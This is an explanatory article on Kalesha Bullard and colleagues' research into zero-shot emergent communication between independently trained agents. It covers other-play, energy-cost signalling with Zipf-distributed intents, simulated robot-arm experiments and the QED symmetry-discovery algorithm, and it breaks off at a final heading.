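# Kalesha Bullard's work on zero-shot emergent communication among artificial agents

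## Why can agents that learned to communicate together not talk to strangers, and what could fix it?

Kalesha Bullard is a computer scientist who studies how artificial agents learn to cooperate. She completed her doctorate, on robots that learn by asking human teachers questions, at the Georgia Institute of Technology in 2019. As a postdoctoral fellow at Facebook AI Research, she was first author of two papers with Franziska Meier, Douwe Kiela, Joelle Pineau and Jakob Foerster. In *Exploring Zero-Shot Emergent Communication in Embodied Multi-Agent Populations* (Bullard, Meier and colleagues, 2020), simulated robot arms signal to one another by moving their joints. *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication* (Bullard, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) uses a simpler game with a short list of possible messages and adds a learning algorithm. In both papers, the authors claim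 that agents can in principle understand signals invented by agents they never trained with, provided that signals take energy to send and some meanings come up more often than others. According to her biography for a robotics workshop (SPAR, 2021), Bullard was about to join DeepMind, and she introduced herself as a research scientist there in a later talk, *Exploring Cooperation & Alignment* (Bullard, 2025).

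### The referential game

Emergent communication is the study of agents that start without a language and develop signals because signalling earns them reward. The usual exercise is the referential game. One agent, the sender, is given something to convey, called an intent, from a fixed list such as "yes", "no", "turn left" and "come here". (The 2021 paper also calls this a goal.) The sender emits a message, and a second agent, the receiver, sees only that message and must name the intent. Both agents get the same reward, which is high when the answer is right. Over thousands of rounds, a training program adjusts both agents, and they develop a protocol, which is a mapping from intents to messages and back.

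Most of this research uses cheap talk, meaning messages that carry no penalty to send and affect only what the receiver believes. It also relies on self-play, in which a sender is tested with the same receiver it trained with. Cross-play, a harder test, pairs a sender from one training run with a receiver from another.

A game with two intents, "yes" and "no", and two messages, 0 and 1, shows the problem. One pair of agents can learn to use 0 for "yes" and 1 for "no", while another pair, trained separately, learns the reverse. Each pair scores 100 per cent in self-play, but if the first pair's sender talks to the second pair's receiver, the receiver misreads every message and the score is zero. Nothing in the game favours either code, so which one a pair learns depends on the random numbers at the start of training. Over many runs, half of the cross-pairings would score 100 per cent and half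 would score zero, so the average would be 50 per cent, the same as guessing.

Longer lists of intents and messages make the problem worse. Five intents and five messages allow 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 perfect codes, and two codes picked at random agree on one intent in five on average. More training doesn't help either, because both pairs already score perfectly on the only measure self-play provides. Muglich, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2022), in *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination*, give the example of a signal 0 that means "cat" in one pair and "dog" in another.

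The problem comes from symmetries, which are relabellings of actions or observations that leave the game unchanged. Swapping 0 and 1 throughout, for example, is a symmetry of the cheap-talk game. Agents that train together can break a symmetry arbitrarily, as long as they break it the same way, but strangers have had no chance to agree on how.

### The lever game and other-play

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) posed the general problem in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. Zero-shot coordination means succeeding at the first attempt with an independently trained partner. ("Zero-shot" can also refer to communicating about unseen data, which *Learning to Communicate with Strangers*, from 2021, distinguishes from communicating with unseen agents, the sense used here.) Hu and colleagues asked which learning rule several firms should all adopt if their self-driving cars must interact in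 traffic but the firms cannot coordinate the cars' strategies beforehand. The designers are allowed to agree on the rule but not on names for the actions and observations, so they cannot use an instruction like "everyone takes the third one".

Their illustration is a game in which two players who cannot talk each pull one of ten levers. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9, but the players score only if both pull the same lever. A pair that practises together will settle on one of the 1-point levers and score 1 every time. That doesn't work with a stranger, because the nine levers look alike. If both players pick one of the nine at random, they match one time in nine, for an expected reward of about 0.11. If both instead look for the lever that stands out, they will choose the tenth and score 0.9 every time.

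Mixing the two choices does not help. If each player pulled the odd lever half the time and a random 1-point lever otherwise, their average score would be 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 1/9, or about 0.25. The odd lever would remain the right choice as long as it was worth more than 0.11 points.

Other-play is a training method that finds such choices. Let π₁ and π₂ be the two players' policies, or rules for choosing actions, and let J be the reward they expect together. Self-play searches for the pair that maximises J(π₁, π₂). Other-play first relabels the partner at random, using a relabelling φ from the game's symmetries, and maximises the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all such relabellings. Always choosing the same 1-point lever then earns little on average, because the relabelling sends the partner to a different lever eight times in nine. No relabelling moves the 0.9-point lever, so agents that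 both choose it still match. When Hu and colleagues ran both methods, self-play agents earned 1.0 in training and failed entirely with strangers, while other-play agents earned 0.9 in both settings. Other-play needs a list of the symmetries in advance, a requirement that Bullard's 2021 algorithm, QED, removes.

The advice to pull the odd lever also depends on who the stranger is. In *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) point out that an agent trained to coordinate with ordinary self-play agents would spread its choices over the 1-point levers, because those agents choose them. Other-play suits a stranger whose designer also had strangers in mind. Treutlein and colleagues also proved that in some games other-play leaves several solutions that score equally well but are incompatible with each other. A shared tie-breaking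 rule would fix this, but zero-shot coordination is supposed to work without arbitrary rules agreed beforehand. A game with a single best solution avoids this problem, and the two Bullard papers are an attempt to describe such a game for communication.

People can often coordinate without agreeing on a plan first by choosing what the economist Thomas Schelling called a "focal point". For example, people asked where they would meet a friend they had lost in New York think of somewhere famous. This works because both friends know the names and reputations of the same places. Bullard and colleagues rule out this approach for their agents because the agents share no labels. They also rule out theories of pragmatic inference, in which a listener reasons from the literal meaning of a speaker's words to the intended one, because the agents' messages have no literal meaning.

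### Cheap messages for common meanings

In a cheap-talk game, no message stands out the way the 0.9 lever does. All messages are interchangeable, so an agent that does not break symmetries arbitrarily cannot signal at all. Bullard and colleagues therefore changed the game in two ways, both taken from the physical world. First, sending a message takes energy, as it does for a robot that has to move its limbs, and different messages take different amounts. Second, intents follow a Zipf distribution, in which the item of rank k has probability proportional to 1/k, a pattern also found in word frequencies and much other human activity. The natural protocol is then to use the message that takes the least energy for the most common intent, the next lowest-energy message for the next most common intent, and so on.

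This example has five intents and five messages, and the messages require 1 to 5 units of energy. The intents have Zipf probabilities, calculated by dividing 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5 by their total, 2.283. The calculations illustrate the idea and are not results from the papers.

| Intent (by rank) | Probability | Cost in the cheapest order | Probability × cost | Cost in the reverse order | Probability × cost |
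|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.438 | 1 | 0.438 | 5 | 2.190 |
| 2 | 0.219 | 2 | 0.438 | 4 | 0.876 |
| 3 | 0.146 | 3 | 0.438 | 3 | 0.438 |
| 4 | 0.109 | 4 | 0.438 | 2 | 0.219 |
| 5 | 0.088 | 5 | 0.438 | 1 | 0.088 |
| Average cost per message | | | 2.19 | | 3.81 |

All 120 codes convey the intent perfectly and differ only in the average effort they take. Exactly one takes the least. It gives the most common intent the easiest message, the next most common intent the next easiest message, and so on. To see why, suppose a code gives an intent with probability p a message that takes effort c, and gives a rarer intent with probability q a message that takes less effort, d. Swapping the two messages lowers the average effort by (p − q) × (c − d), which is positive because p > q and c > d. Any code with such a pair can be improved this way, and only the ordered code has no such pair. Two agents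 that had never met would therefore arrive at the same code if each looked for the perfect code that takes the least effort on average.

Unlike a lever player, who gives up a tenth of a point to coordinate with strangers, a sender in the game where messages use energy gives up nothing, because the code that works best with its own partner also works best with strangers. This depends on the strict inequalities. If several messages use the same amount of energy, which Bullard and colleagues call energy degeneracy, the symmetry returns and the agents have no reason to prefer one of those messages over another.

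A sender could save still more energy by using the lowest-energy message, which has an energy of 1, for every intent. To prevent this, the reward for accuracy has to outweigh the saving. In the 2021 experiments, energy has a weight of 0.3 in the training objective, so on the figures above, sending only that message would save about 0.36. It would also raise the receiver's prediction loss (the average of −log of the probability that it gives to the right intent) from near 0 to about 1.43, which is more than the saving. The receiver would then do best to guess intent 1 every time and would be right 44 per cent of the time. A protocol has to beat this majority baseline before anyone can say that strangers are communicating.

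Training may not find the best code, even though one exists. If a pair of agents reverses the order of intents 1 and 2, the average energy rises by 0.438 − 0.219, or 0.22, a tenth of the total. Reversing intents 4 and 5 raises it by only 0.109 − 0.088, or 0.02. Energy has a weight of 0.3 in the training objective, so the objective changes by less than 0.007, which is too little to affect the optimiser much. Bullard and colleagues saw much this pattern in the robot-arm experiments, where intent 1 generally had the lowest energy throughout, while rare intents such as 4 and 5 continued to change order.

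The pair also can't easily correct the mistake. If only the sender swaps the two messages, the receiver still reads them the old way, and about 20 per cent of all messages are misread for a saving of 0.02. Both agents have to switch at the same time. The 2020 paper calls this lock-in and lists it among the main obstacles to training.

The same slip can do more damage with a stranger. A receiver that learned the correct order will misread every intent 4 and every intent 5 from this sender, again about 20 per cent of the total. If the slip had been in intents 1 and 2, it would misread 66 per cent. Bullard and colleagues observe that in self-play the damage from an imperfect protocol is proportional to the imperfection. Between strangers, an imperfect protocol can fail completely. This seems to me the main difficulty with the proposal, more than whether a best code exists.

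### What both sides have to share

One code stands out only if messages differ in cost and intents differ in frequency. If all five intents were equally common, each of the 120 codes would have the same average cost, 3.00. The codes would also tie if every message cost the same, however uneven the intents. When Bullard and colleagues removed either assumption, their agents did no better with strangers than the majority baseline.

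The agents must also train under matching conditions. Suppose a sender trained where "yes" is the most common intent and a receiver trained where "no" is. Each has learned to save effort by giving its most common intent the easiest message, so the receiver reads the sender's "yes" as "no". Two robots with different bodies could fail in the same way if a gesture that is easy for one is hard for the other. Bullard and her colleagues therefore describe the effort each message takes and the distribution of intents as common knowledge, which ordinarily means that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. Their agents know less than that. They aren't told how much effort messages take or that there is a pattern to exploit, and they learn about both only through reward. The experiments give them identical conditions in every training run and, in the 2020 paper, identical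 bodies. Whether machines from different makers would face such similar conditions is a separate question.

Designers often add an entropy penalty to the training objective to make an agent's choices more or less random. Bullard and her coauthors use a small entropy term in their 2021 paper to encourage exploration, but they say such terms can't replace the energy cost without further assumptions. Each designer chooses a penalty, and the designer of the other agent may have chosen differently, whereas the energy cost is part of the environment and is the same for every agent.

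Entropy is also unsuited to this purpose because it measures how evenly an agent spreads its choices, regardless of which choices they are. Swapping any two messages leaves the entropy unchanged, so all 120 codes receive the same penalty. A designer could break the tie by assigning each message its own arbitrary penalty, such as 1 for one message and 2 for another. But this would help with strangers only if their designers had adopted the same penalties, and designers who can share a list of penalties could just as well share the code.

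## Can a stranger read the gestures of a simulated robot arm?

In their 2020 paper, Bullard and colleagues tested the energy scheme on ten agents, each a simulated robot arm with four joints. The arms are fixed in place and have nothing to touch, so their movements serve only as signals. The agents play the referential game with up to ten intents, and the sender's message is a short gesture.

### How an arm sends a message

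A gesture lasts five time steps. At each step the sender, a small neural network, receives the intent and the current position and rotation of every joint, and outputs how fast each joint should turn about each of three axes. That makes 12 numbers per step and 60 for the whole gesture. A geometrical calculation called forward kinematics then determines where the arm moves, keeping its links attached to one another. The joints have no limits, so the arm can twist in ways a real one could not. The receiver, a second network, gets the full record of the motion and assigns a probability to each intent.

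The program adds random noise to every movement. For rotations, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.4 radians, about 23 degrees. Bullard and colleagues include it because real motors and sensors are imperfect and because random variation helps a learner explore. The energy scheme also depends on it. Without noise, a sender could mark ten intents with ten almost identical twitches that use almost no energy, and a receiver with exact measurements could still tell them apart. The gestures would then differ too little in energy for the differences to matter. Noise makes similar gestures hard to distinguish, so the gestures have to differ more, and some have to take more energy than others.

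Training minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

L(prediction) = −log p(g | τ)

L(energy) = ‖I × (ω₁:T − ω₀:T−1)‖²

In the first, g is the true intent, τ is the motion, and p is the probability the receiver assigns to g after seeing τ. The loss is about 0.05 when the receiver is 95 per cent sure of the right answer and 2.3 when it is only 10 per cent sure. In the second, ω is the angular velocity of the joints over the T = 5 steps, and I is the moment of inertia, which measures how hard a part is to turn. The change in angular velocity from one step to the next, multiplied by I, stands for torque, or turning force. An arm is therefore penalised for speeding up, slowing down or reversing, but not for turning steadily, and doubling a change of speed quadruples the penalty.

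Each training round uses 1,024 intents. Because every step from intent to guess is differentiable, the program can trace the receiver's error back through the motion and adjust the sender as well. This gives partners who train together very detailed feedback that strangers don't get.

Bullard and colleagues compared four versions of the game with ten intents, with or without the energy penalty and with intents that were either equally common or Zipf-distributed. In all four, training partners reached near-perfect accuracy. The penalty slowed learning but cut energy use by several orders of magnitude. The researchers then paired each sender with receivers it had not trained with, and agents in all four versions failed to understand strangers straight away.

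Agents whose intents followed a Zipf distribution did somewhat better in cross-play than agents whose intents were equally common. Bullard and colleagues take this as a sign that uneven frequencies help independent agents set the same priorities. Some of the advantage could come from guessing, since always choosing the most common of ten intents is right 34 per cent of the time under Zipf and 10 per cent when all are equally common.

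There was already some evidence that senders develop a common pattern. *Towards Emerging Nonverbal Communication Protocols for Multi-Robot Populations*, a workshop abstract by Bullard, Foerster and colleagues, used the same kind of arm with 100 intents and a population of 500. When all intents were equally common, the energy of a gesture did not depend on its intent, so a newcomer could learn nothing about the intent from the energy. When intents followed a Zipf distribution, energy varied with an intent's rank, and the energy penalty made the pattern clearer. The abstract includes no test with strangers.

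Cross-play could therefore have failed because the senders did not share a code, or because they shared one that the receivers had not learned. A receiver with only one partner can learn to recognise that partner's particular gestures without using their energy as a cue.

### The external observer

To separate the two explanations, Bullard and colleagues stopped training the ten senders and brought in a new receiver with random starting weights, which they call an external observer. They trained it to interpret eight of the senders and tested it on the other two. The observer's training ran for 500 rounds with two or five intents and 1,000 rounds with ten, although its accuracy settled after about 100. The observer saw the whole motion in one version of the test and received only a single number, the energy the motion had used, in the other.

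Whether this is still "zero-shot" depends on the definition. The observer has never met the two test senders, and no sender has ever adapted to the observer, but the observer has learned from eight other senders trained by the same method. Treutlein and colleagues treat learning from other agents' behaviour as a different problem, because it produces a best response to whatever those agents do. Bullard and colleagues make a similar distinction in their 2021 paper, writing that zero-shot coordination does not assume a population of teams is given as part of the problem. By that standard, the real zero-shot test was direct cross-play, which the arms failed.

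Other researchers use the term more loosely. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained 32 partners separately in a cooking game, then trained a new agent to work with frozen copies of them from the end of training and from earlier points. They tested this agent with unfamiliar agents and with 114 people. They call this zero-shot coordination, though their agent had practised with a varied pool much as the external observer had. *Learning Translations* (Cope and McBurney, 2024) separates problems by whether an agent has data about the agents it will meet, which zero-shot work typically rules out. It defines a separate problem in which a newcomer learns from recordings of the community it is about to join. Bullard's observer falls between the two, since it has plenty of data, but about different senders.

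Unlike arms from different makers, these arms also share one piece of code, run from different random starting points. This is normal in the field. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested whether runs of the same code are a fair substitute for independently written programs. They trained other-play agents with eleven variants of the code in a cooperative game called Yokai. Agents scored 4.89 on average with strangers from the same variant and 4.85 with strangers from a different one. This is reassuring for other-play in Yokai, but the result may not carry over to the arms, because they learned by ordinary self-play, which gives them no protection against arbitrary habits.

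Even on the strict definition, the observer test is useful because it measures whether independently trained senders have something in common. The observer must answer after seeing one gesture, so it can't adjust to a new partner over time as a cook in a shared kitchen can. If every sender had invented an arbitrary code, studying eight of them would not help with a ninth, so a score clearly above the majority baseline means that the senders share something. This could be any habit that the training method tends to produce, not necessarily the ideal code.

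### What the observer could read

The table gives the observer's accuracy on the two test senders, as reported in the December 2020 revision of Bullard and colleagues' paper. All senders in the table trained with receivers that saw the whole motion. "Pretraining" is an extra stage in which senders learn to move with little effort before they learn to communicate.

| Intents | Majority baseline | Motion, no pretraining | Energy value, no pretraining | Motion, pretraining | Energy value, pretraining |
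|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.995 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

An observer that received the energy value beat the baseline on every task. With two intents it was almost always right, because the energy used by the gestures for each intent overlapped very little. An observer that saw the motion instead did much worse. Without pretraining, it beat the baseline only with two intents, and only slightly.

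The motion contains all the information in the energy value, since anyone who knows the formula can calculate the energy from the joint speeds. So the senders had encoded the meaning in energy, and the observer mostly failed to find it unaided. Scores below the baseline suggest that it had learned details peculiar to its eight training senders, which misled it about the other two.

Bullard and colleagues also trained senders whose partners received only the energy value, so the training did not reward gestures for looking distinctive in any other way. Without pretraining, an observer given their full motion scored 0.67, 0.44 and 0.34 on the three tasks. These scores equal the majority baselines, which come from always naming the most common intent. With the energy value, the observer scored 0.997, 0.60 and 0.55.

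Energy is a hard cue to find because nothing in a list of 60 numbers shows which combination of them matters. Other media may offer a more obvious cue. Kim (2026), in *Drawing with Strangers*, found that agents that communicate by sketching understand outsiders better when they train in larger groups, because their sketches come to look more like the things they depict.

Even with the energy value, accuracy fell as the list of intents grew. The authors' own analysis in terms of information theory helps to explain why. The information that energy gives about the intent is

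I(intent; energy) = H(intent) − H(intent | energy),

where H is entropy, the uncertainty about the intent before and after seeing the energy value. The Zipf distribution fixes the first term, so a perfect code has to bring the second down to zero. With two intents, that means removing about 0.9 bits of uncertainty. With five it is 2.1 bits and with ten 2.9, all of which have to fit into one noisy number.

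The senders also need to agree on how much energy their gestures use, not just the order of the gestures. The observer sees each gesture on its own, so it can't tell that one is, say, this sender's second easiest. It can only compare the gesture's energy with the amounts that other senders used. It would misread a new sender with the right order but a wider spread of energies.

The scores for long lists are also easy to overrate, because common intents dominate them. With ten intents, an observer that read the three most common ones perfectly and missed the other seven would score 0.63. An observer could therefore score 0.61 while understanding less than a third of the vocabulary.

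### Why the rare intents keep changing places

When Bullard and colleagues tracked the energy of each gesture during training with five intents, the gestures for the rarer intents kept changing order. One cause is that, as in the earlier example, putting them in the best order saves very little energy, and it saves even less when there are more intents. With ten intents, the ninth and tenth differ in frequency by only 0.004, and the number of possible orders rises from 120 to more than 3.6 million.

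A second cause is that energy values lie on a line, so two gestures in the wrong order must pass through the same energy to change places. If the receiver sees only energy, it can't tell the two intents apart while they overlap. The prediction loss therefore rises before the energy loss can fall, and the gestures tend to stay in the wrong order. A receiver that sees the whole motion can still distinguish the gestures by their shape, so their energies can cross freely. The researchers saw more reordering in that case, which they attribute to the much larger number of ways a sender can vary a full motion.

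Free movement makes it easier both to correct a wrong order and to lose a right one, but it may help on balance. Without pretraining, senders whose partners saw the whole motion were easier to read from energy alone than senders whose partners saw only energy, by 0.76 to 0.60 with five intents and 0.61 to 0.55 with ten. Still, two senders that stop training at different times can easily end up with different orders for their rare intents.

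Pretraining was meant to reduce this reshuffling. Senders first learned to minimise torque for all intents, so that every gesture started from a similar, low energy and needed to change less. This helped only in some cases. For the senders in the table, the score from energy rose slightly with two intents but fell from 0.76 to 0.70 with five and from 0.61 to 0.56 with ten. For senders whose partners saw only energy, it rose from 0.60 to 0.70 with five intents and hardly changed with ten.

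The large gain came when the observer saw the motion and had to tell ten intents apart. Pretraining raised its accuracy from 0.30 to 0.56, the same as with the energy value, so the observer seems to have found a shared cue by itself. It is strange that this happened only here, because with five intents pretraining brought the observer no higher than the baseline.

It is also hard to know how far to trust any single score, because each rests on only two test senders and Bullard and colleagues give no error bars. Each sender produced 1,024 gestures per round, so random variation in the choice of gestures adds only about one percentage point of uncertainty. Differences between senders could add far more, but two senders are too few to measure them.

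### Where the text and the tables disagree

Two claims in the December version contradict its results. In the introduction, the authors credit pretraining for an accuracy of 61 per cent with ten intents, but the results table has 0.61 for senders without pretraining and 0.56 for senders with it. They also write in a caption that coordination is best with pretraining and the energy value, but the best scores with five and ten intents both came without pretraining. The second claim is that an observer given the motion, without pretraining, failed to beat the majority baseline on any of the three tasks, but with two intents it scored 0.75 against a baseline of 0.67.

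An earlier version of the paper probably explains both. There, Bullard and colleagues reported scores without pretraining of 0.58, 0.12 and 0.19 from the motion and 0.97, 0.76 and 0.29 from the energy value. The motion scored below the baseline every time. With ten intents, pretraining raised the score from energy from 0.29 to 0.56, and the introduction credited it with 56 per cent. It looks as if the authors replaced the numbers but left some of the old conclusions in place.

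The size of the revision matters more than the slips. With ten intents and no pretraining, the score from energy rose from 0.29, which is below the baseline, to 0.61. If that change came from running the same experiment again, a repeat can change a score by more than the 0.26 that pretraining added at best. The advantage of energy over motion is better supported. Without pretraining, among senders whose partners saw the whole motion, the observer did better with the energy value on all three tasks in both versions. It scored 0.97 with two intents and 0.76 with five both times.

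## Can agents discover for themselves which messages are interchangeable?

With robot arms, it is hard to tell whether unfamiliar agents fail to communicate because the energy scheme is wrong or because training is difficult. Both papers therefore include a referential game small enough to check by hand. It has five intents, whose frequencies follow a Zipf distribution, and a short list of messages, each requiring a fixed amount of energy. The receiver sees which message the sender chose, but not how much energy it requires.

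One version of the game has ten messages, each with a different cost. The other has 17 messages at five cost levels, with one message at the lowest level and four at each of the others. Bullard and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot that moves around a grid. Each step has a cost, and a camera records only where the robot stops. If the robot can stay put or move one to four squares north, south, east or west, it has 17 possible messages.

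In 2020, Bullard and colleagues trained five pairs of agents on each game by ordinary self-play. In cross-play, the agents scored 0.58 with ten messages and 0.35 with 17, compared with 0.15 and 0.20 without the energy cost. The energy cost helped in both games, but the score with 17 messages was still below the majority baseline of 0.44. The 0.58 is also uncertain, because scores varied by about 0.22 from one pairing to another.

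### Why messages of equal cost cause trouble

The 17-message game has what Bullard and colleagues call energy degeneracy, a term borrowed from physics, where several quantum states can have the same energy. Two partners use the least energy to communicate when they stay put for intent 1 and use the four one-step moves for the other four intents. They can assign those moves in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways, all of which work perfectly and use the same amount of energy.

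A short calculation, not taken from the papers, illustrates the effect on agents that have not trained together. Suppose two pairs have each found one of the 24 protocols. A sender from one pair and a receiver from the other will agree on intent 1, which comes up 44 per cent of the time, and on each other intent one time in four. Their expected score is 0.44 + 0.56/4, or 0.58. In the 2021 paper, the best self-play policies scored 0.57 in cross-play on this game. The tie between the one-step moves is therefore enough to explain their low score, and more training would not remove the tie.

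To be understood by strangers, a sender has to treat all four one-step moves as the same message. That level can then carry only one intent, and the rarer intents have to move to levels that use more energy. If the levels use 1 to 5 units, the average energy per message rises from 1.56 to 2.19. In this game, the agents therefore have to accept a worse result in exchange for compatibility, as the lever players do.

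### Other-play for messages

Other-play finds the compatible protocol if someone supplies the list of relabellings. Let π₁(a | g) be the probability that the sender uses message a for intent g, and let π₂(g | a) be the probability that the receiver assigns to g after seeing a. The agents then maximise

Σ p(g) × E[log Σ π₁(a | g) π₂(g | φ(a))] − 0.3 × Σ p(g) π₁(a | g) C(a)

Here p(g) is the frequency of the intent, C(a) is the cost of the message, and E is the average over all relabellings φ. The outer sum in the first term runs over intents and the inner one over messages, while the sum in the second term runs over both. The first term rewards the receiver for giving a high probability to the right intent after φ has replaced the sender's message with an equivalent one. The second term is the energy penalty. If the only relabelling leaves every message alone, the formula reduces to self-play.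 (The formula leaves out the small entropy term, which has a weight of 0.01.)

In the 17-message game, each level of four messages can be shuffled in 24 ways, so there are 24⁴, or 331,776, possible relabellings. If a sender moves one step north for intent 2 and one step east for intent 3, then after a random shuffle the receiver is equally likely to see any of the four one-step moves in either case, so it cannot tell the two intents apart. The sender can avoid this only by giving each intent its own level.

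In an appendix, Bullard and colleagues try to derive the properties of the best protocol from this objective. They conclude that the best protocol maximises the information that a message's class carries about the intent and minimises cost, which fits the example. They also conclude that, for each intent, the protocol minimises the cross-entropy between a uniform distribution over all messages and the sender's own distribution. This is the same as minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them. The KL divergence from p to q is Σ p × log(p/q). It is zero when the distributions are identical and infinite when something possible under p has zero probability under q.

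That last property can't be right. In the ten-message game, the best sender uses one message for each intent and never uses the other nine, so the divergence is infinite for the protocol the derivation is supposed to describe. The error comes from a step that uses Jensen's inequality, which gives only a bound on the objective. The case for a single best protocol rests on the simpler argument that swapping two messages always saves energy if they are in the wrong order.

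### How QED works

Other-play still needs the list of relabellings in advance, according to *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026). Searching the game directly for symmetries soon becomes impractical. Seventeen messages can be rearranged in about 356 trillion ways, and a full search would have to check whether each arrangement left the rules and rewards unchanged. Larger games also have states and observations to relabel.

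Quasi-Equivalence Discovery, or QED, looks at trained policies instead. Separate training runs break ties in different ways, so comparing them shows which messages can take each other's place. The arbitrary choices that spoil cross-play become the evidence for finding the symmetries. The procedure has five steps:

1. Put every message in a class of its own, train a set of sender–receiver pairs, and keep the top 10 per cent.
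2. For each intent, list all the messages that the remaining senders use for it.
3. Treat the messages on each list as interchangeable, and merge lists that overlap.
4. Train a new set of pairs with other-play, using relabellings that shuffle messages within each class.
5. Test the new senders with their own partners and with the other receivers in the set. Stop if the two scores are almost equal, and otherwise return to step 2.

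Suppose that every remaining pair has found one of the protocols that require the least movement in the 17-message game. In the first round, all the senders stay put for intent 1 but use different one-step moves for intent 2, so QED puts the one-step moves in a single class. Because that class can now carry only one intent, the senders use two-step moves for intents 3, 4 and 5 in the second round. Different pairs match these moves to the intents differently, so QED merges them too. It merges the three-step moves in the third round and the four-step moves in the fourth. In the fifth, agents do as well with strangers as with their partners, so the procedure stops.

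A later round can fill in an incomplete class. For example, QED might miss one of the four-step moves because no remaining sender happened to use it. In the next round, some senders would use that move for intent 5 and others would use the three that QED had already grouped, so all four would end up on the same list.

This small game does not strictly need QED. The agents never see how much energy each message uses, but the training program uses those values to calculate the energy penalty, so a programmer could sort the messages into classes directly. The game is a useful test of QED because the correct classes are known.

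### What the experiments found

Bullard and colleagues compared QED with self-play and with other-play given the correct symmetries from the start. The table gives average scores for ten pairs. A score is the probability that the receiver assigns to the true intent, so 0.93 does not mean that 7 per cent of the answers were wrong.

| Method | 10 messages, partners | 10 messages, strangers | 17 messages, partners | 17 messages, strangers |
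|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority baseline | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Self-play | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.95 | 0.24 |
| Self-play, best policies only | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.57 |
| Other-play with correct symmetries | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| QED | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

The ten-message game has a single best protocol, yet agents trained by ordinary self-play scored only 0.42 with partners they hadn't trained with. Keeping only the best policies raised this to 0.96 without changing the game or the learning rule, so some runs had found the best protocol while many others got stuck on worse ones. The 2020 result of 0.58 also looks better in light of this, since much of the shortfall probably came from poor training.

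A designer can filter policies in this way without knowing anything about the stranger, because the filter uses only the policies' results with their own partners. The designer does have to train many pairs and discard most of them, which is easy with networks this small but would be hard with robot arms.

In the 17-message game, filtering raised the score with strangers from 0.24 to 0.57, and other-play raised it to 0.93. The first gain came from better optimisation and the second from handling the ties. Both problems barely affected agents' scores with their own partners, which were 0.95 for unfiltered pairs and 0.96 for filtered ones. Yet most unfiltered pairs can't have been using the lowest-energy messages, because strangers would then have scored about 0.58.

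On the 17-message game, QED and other-play with the correct symmetries have the same average to four decimal places, 0.9323, and the same spread. One would expect this if QED found exactly the right classes and its last round then repeated the other-play experiment from the same random starting points. The match is good evidence that QED recovered the symmetries, but it is not an independent measurement of how well agents communicate once they know them.

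Bullard and colleagues also ran QED on the 17-message game without one or both of their assumptions. With equally common intents, strangers scored 0.20 whether or not messages had a cost. With Zipf frequencies but no message costs, they scored 0.27. With both Zipf frequencies and message costs, they scored 0.93.

The agents in this condition scored 0.27, below the majority baseline of 0.44, because they were not communicating, not because they misled each other. A receiver that learns nothing from the message should report the Zipf frequencies as its probabilities, which would give the true intent an average probability of 0.28, the sum of the squared frequencies. Unfiltered self-play agents scored 0.24 with 17 messages, slightly worse than they would have done by ignoring each other.

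When messages are costly and all intents are equally common, QED puts all 17 messages in one class, because different senders use the lowest-cost message for different intents. But messages with different costs are not interchangeable, since swapping them changes the reward. The real symmetry is between the intents, and QED looks only for symmetries between messages. The mistake does no harm here, because strangers with no shared names for equally common intents could not have communicated anyway.

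### How independent are the strangers?

In other games, a wrong class could do a great deal of harm. Bullard and colleagues warn that poor protocols can lead QED to learn the wrong classes. Suppose, for example, that one of the remaining senders in the ten-message game has swapped the messages for intents 1 and 2. Messages 1 and 2 then appear on the same list, so QED merges them. In the next round, the merged class carries intent 1, so intent 2 moves to message 3, intent 3 to message 4, and so on. A stranger with the correct classes still uses message 2 for intent 2 and message 3 for intent 3. The receiver will misread 56 per cent of what the stranger sends, which is everything except intent 1.

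The stopping rule would not catch this error. All the pairs in the new set train with the same wrong classes, so they understand one another and cross-play matches self-play. Even if QED merged every message, the scores would match, because no pair could communicate. Equal scores show that the agents in the set are compatible, but not that the classes are correct. The filter therefore has to keep bad policies out from the start. It should usually catch a swap between intents 1 and 2, but it could easily miss one between intents 4 and 5, because that swap barely changes the training objective. If QED merged those two messages, the receiver would misread only intent 5, which makes up 9 per cent of messages.

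This also affects what "stranger" means in the results. QED keeps one list of classes, trains the whole set of pairs with it, and then tests those pairs on each other. The pairs start from different random weights and never train together, but they share information that QED extracted from a common pool of earlier policies. Cross-play within the set also determines when the procedure stops, so the final test is also part of the method.

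Treutlein and colleagues propose that designers in zero-shot coordination may share high-level ideas but not random seeds, parameters or code. Under that rule, two firms could agree to use QED, but each would have to train its own pool of policies and find its own classes. Bullard and colleagues report no cross-play between separate runs of QED. Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Return Symmetries*, later had each agent discover symmetries separately before cross-play. QED would probably pass the same test in the 17-message game, because any pool of good policies should reveal the same four ties. In a harder game, two pools could easily lead to different classes.

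The test game is also about as simple as a communication game can be. The sender sends one message, the receiver makes one guess, and the episode ends. The networks have no hidden layers, so each is in effect a table with an adjustable number for every pair of intent and message. The program calculates the exact gradient instead of estimating it from samples. QED also has to recognise when two senders have used the same message, which is easy with a list of 17 messages. Two robot arms will almost never make exactly the same gesture, so QED would need some other way to decide which movements count as the same message. Bullard and colleagues name continuous movement as future work.

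### Could agents do without the list?

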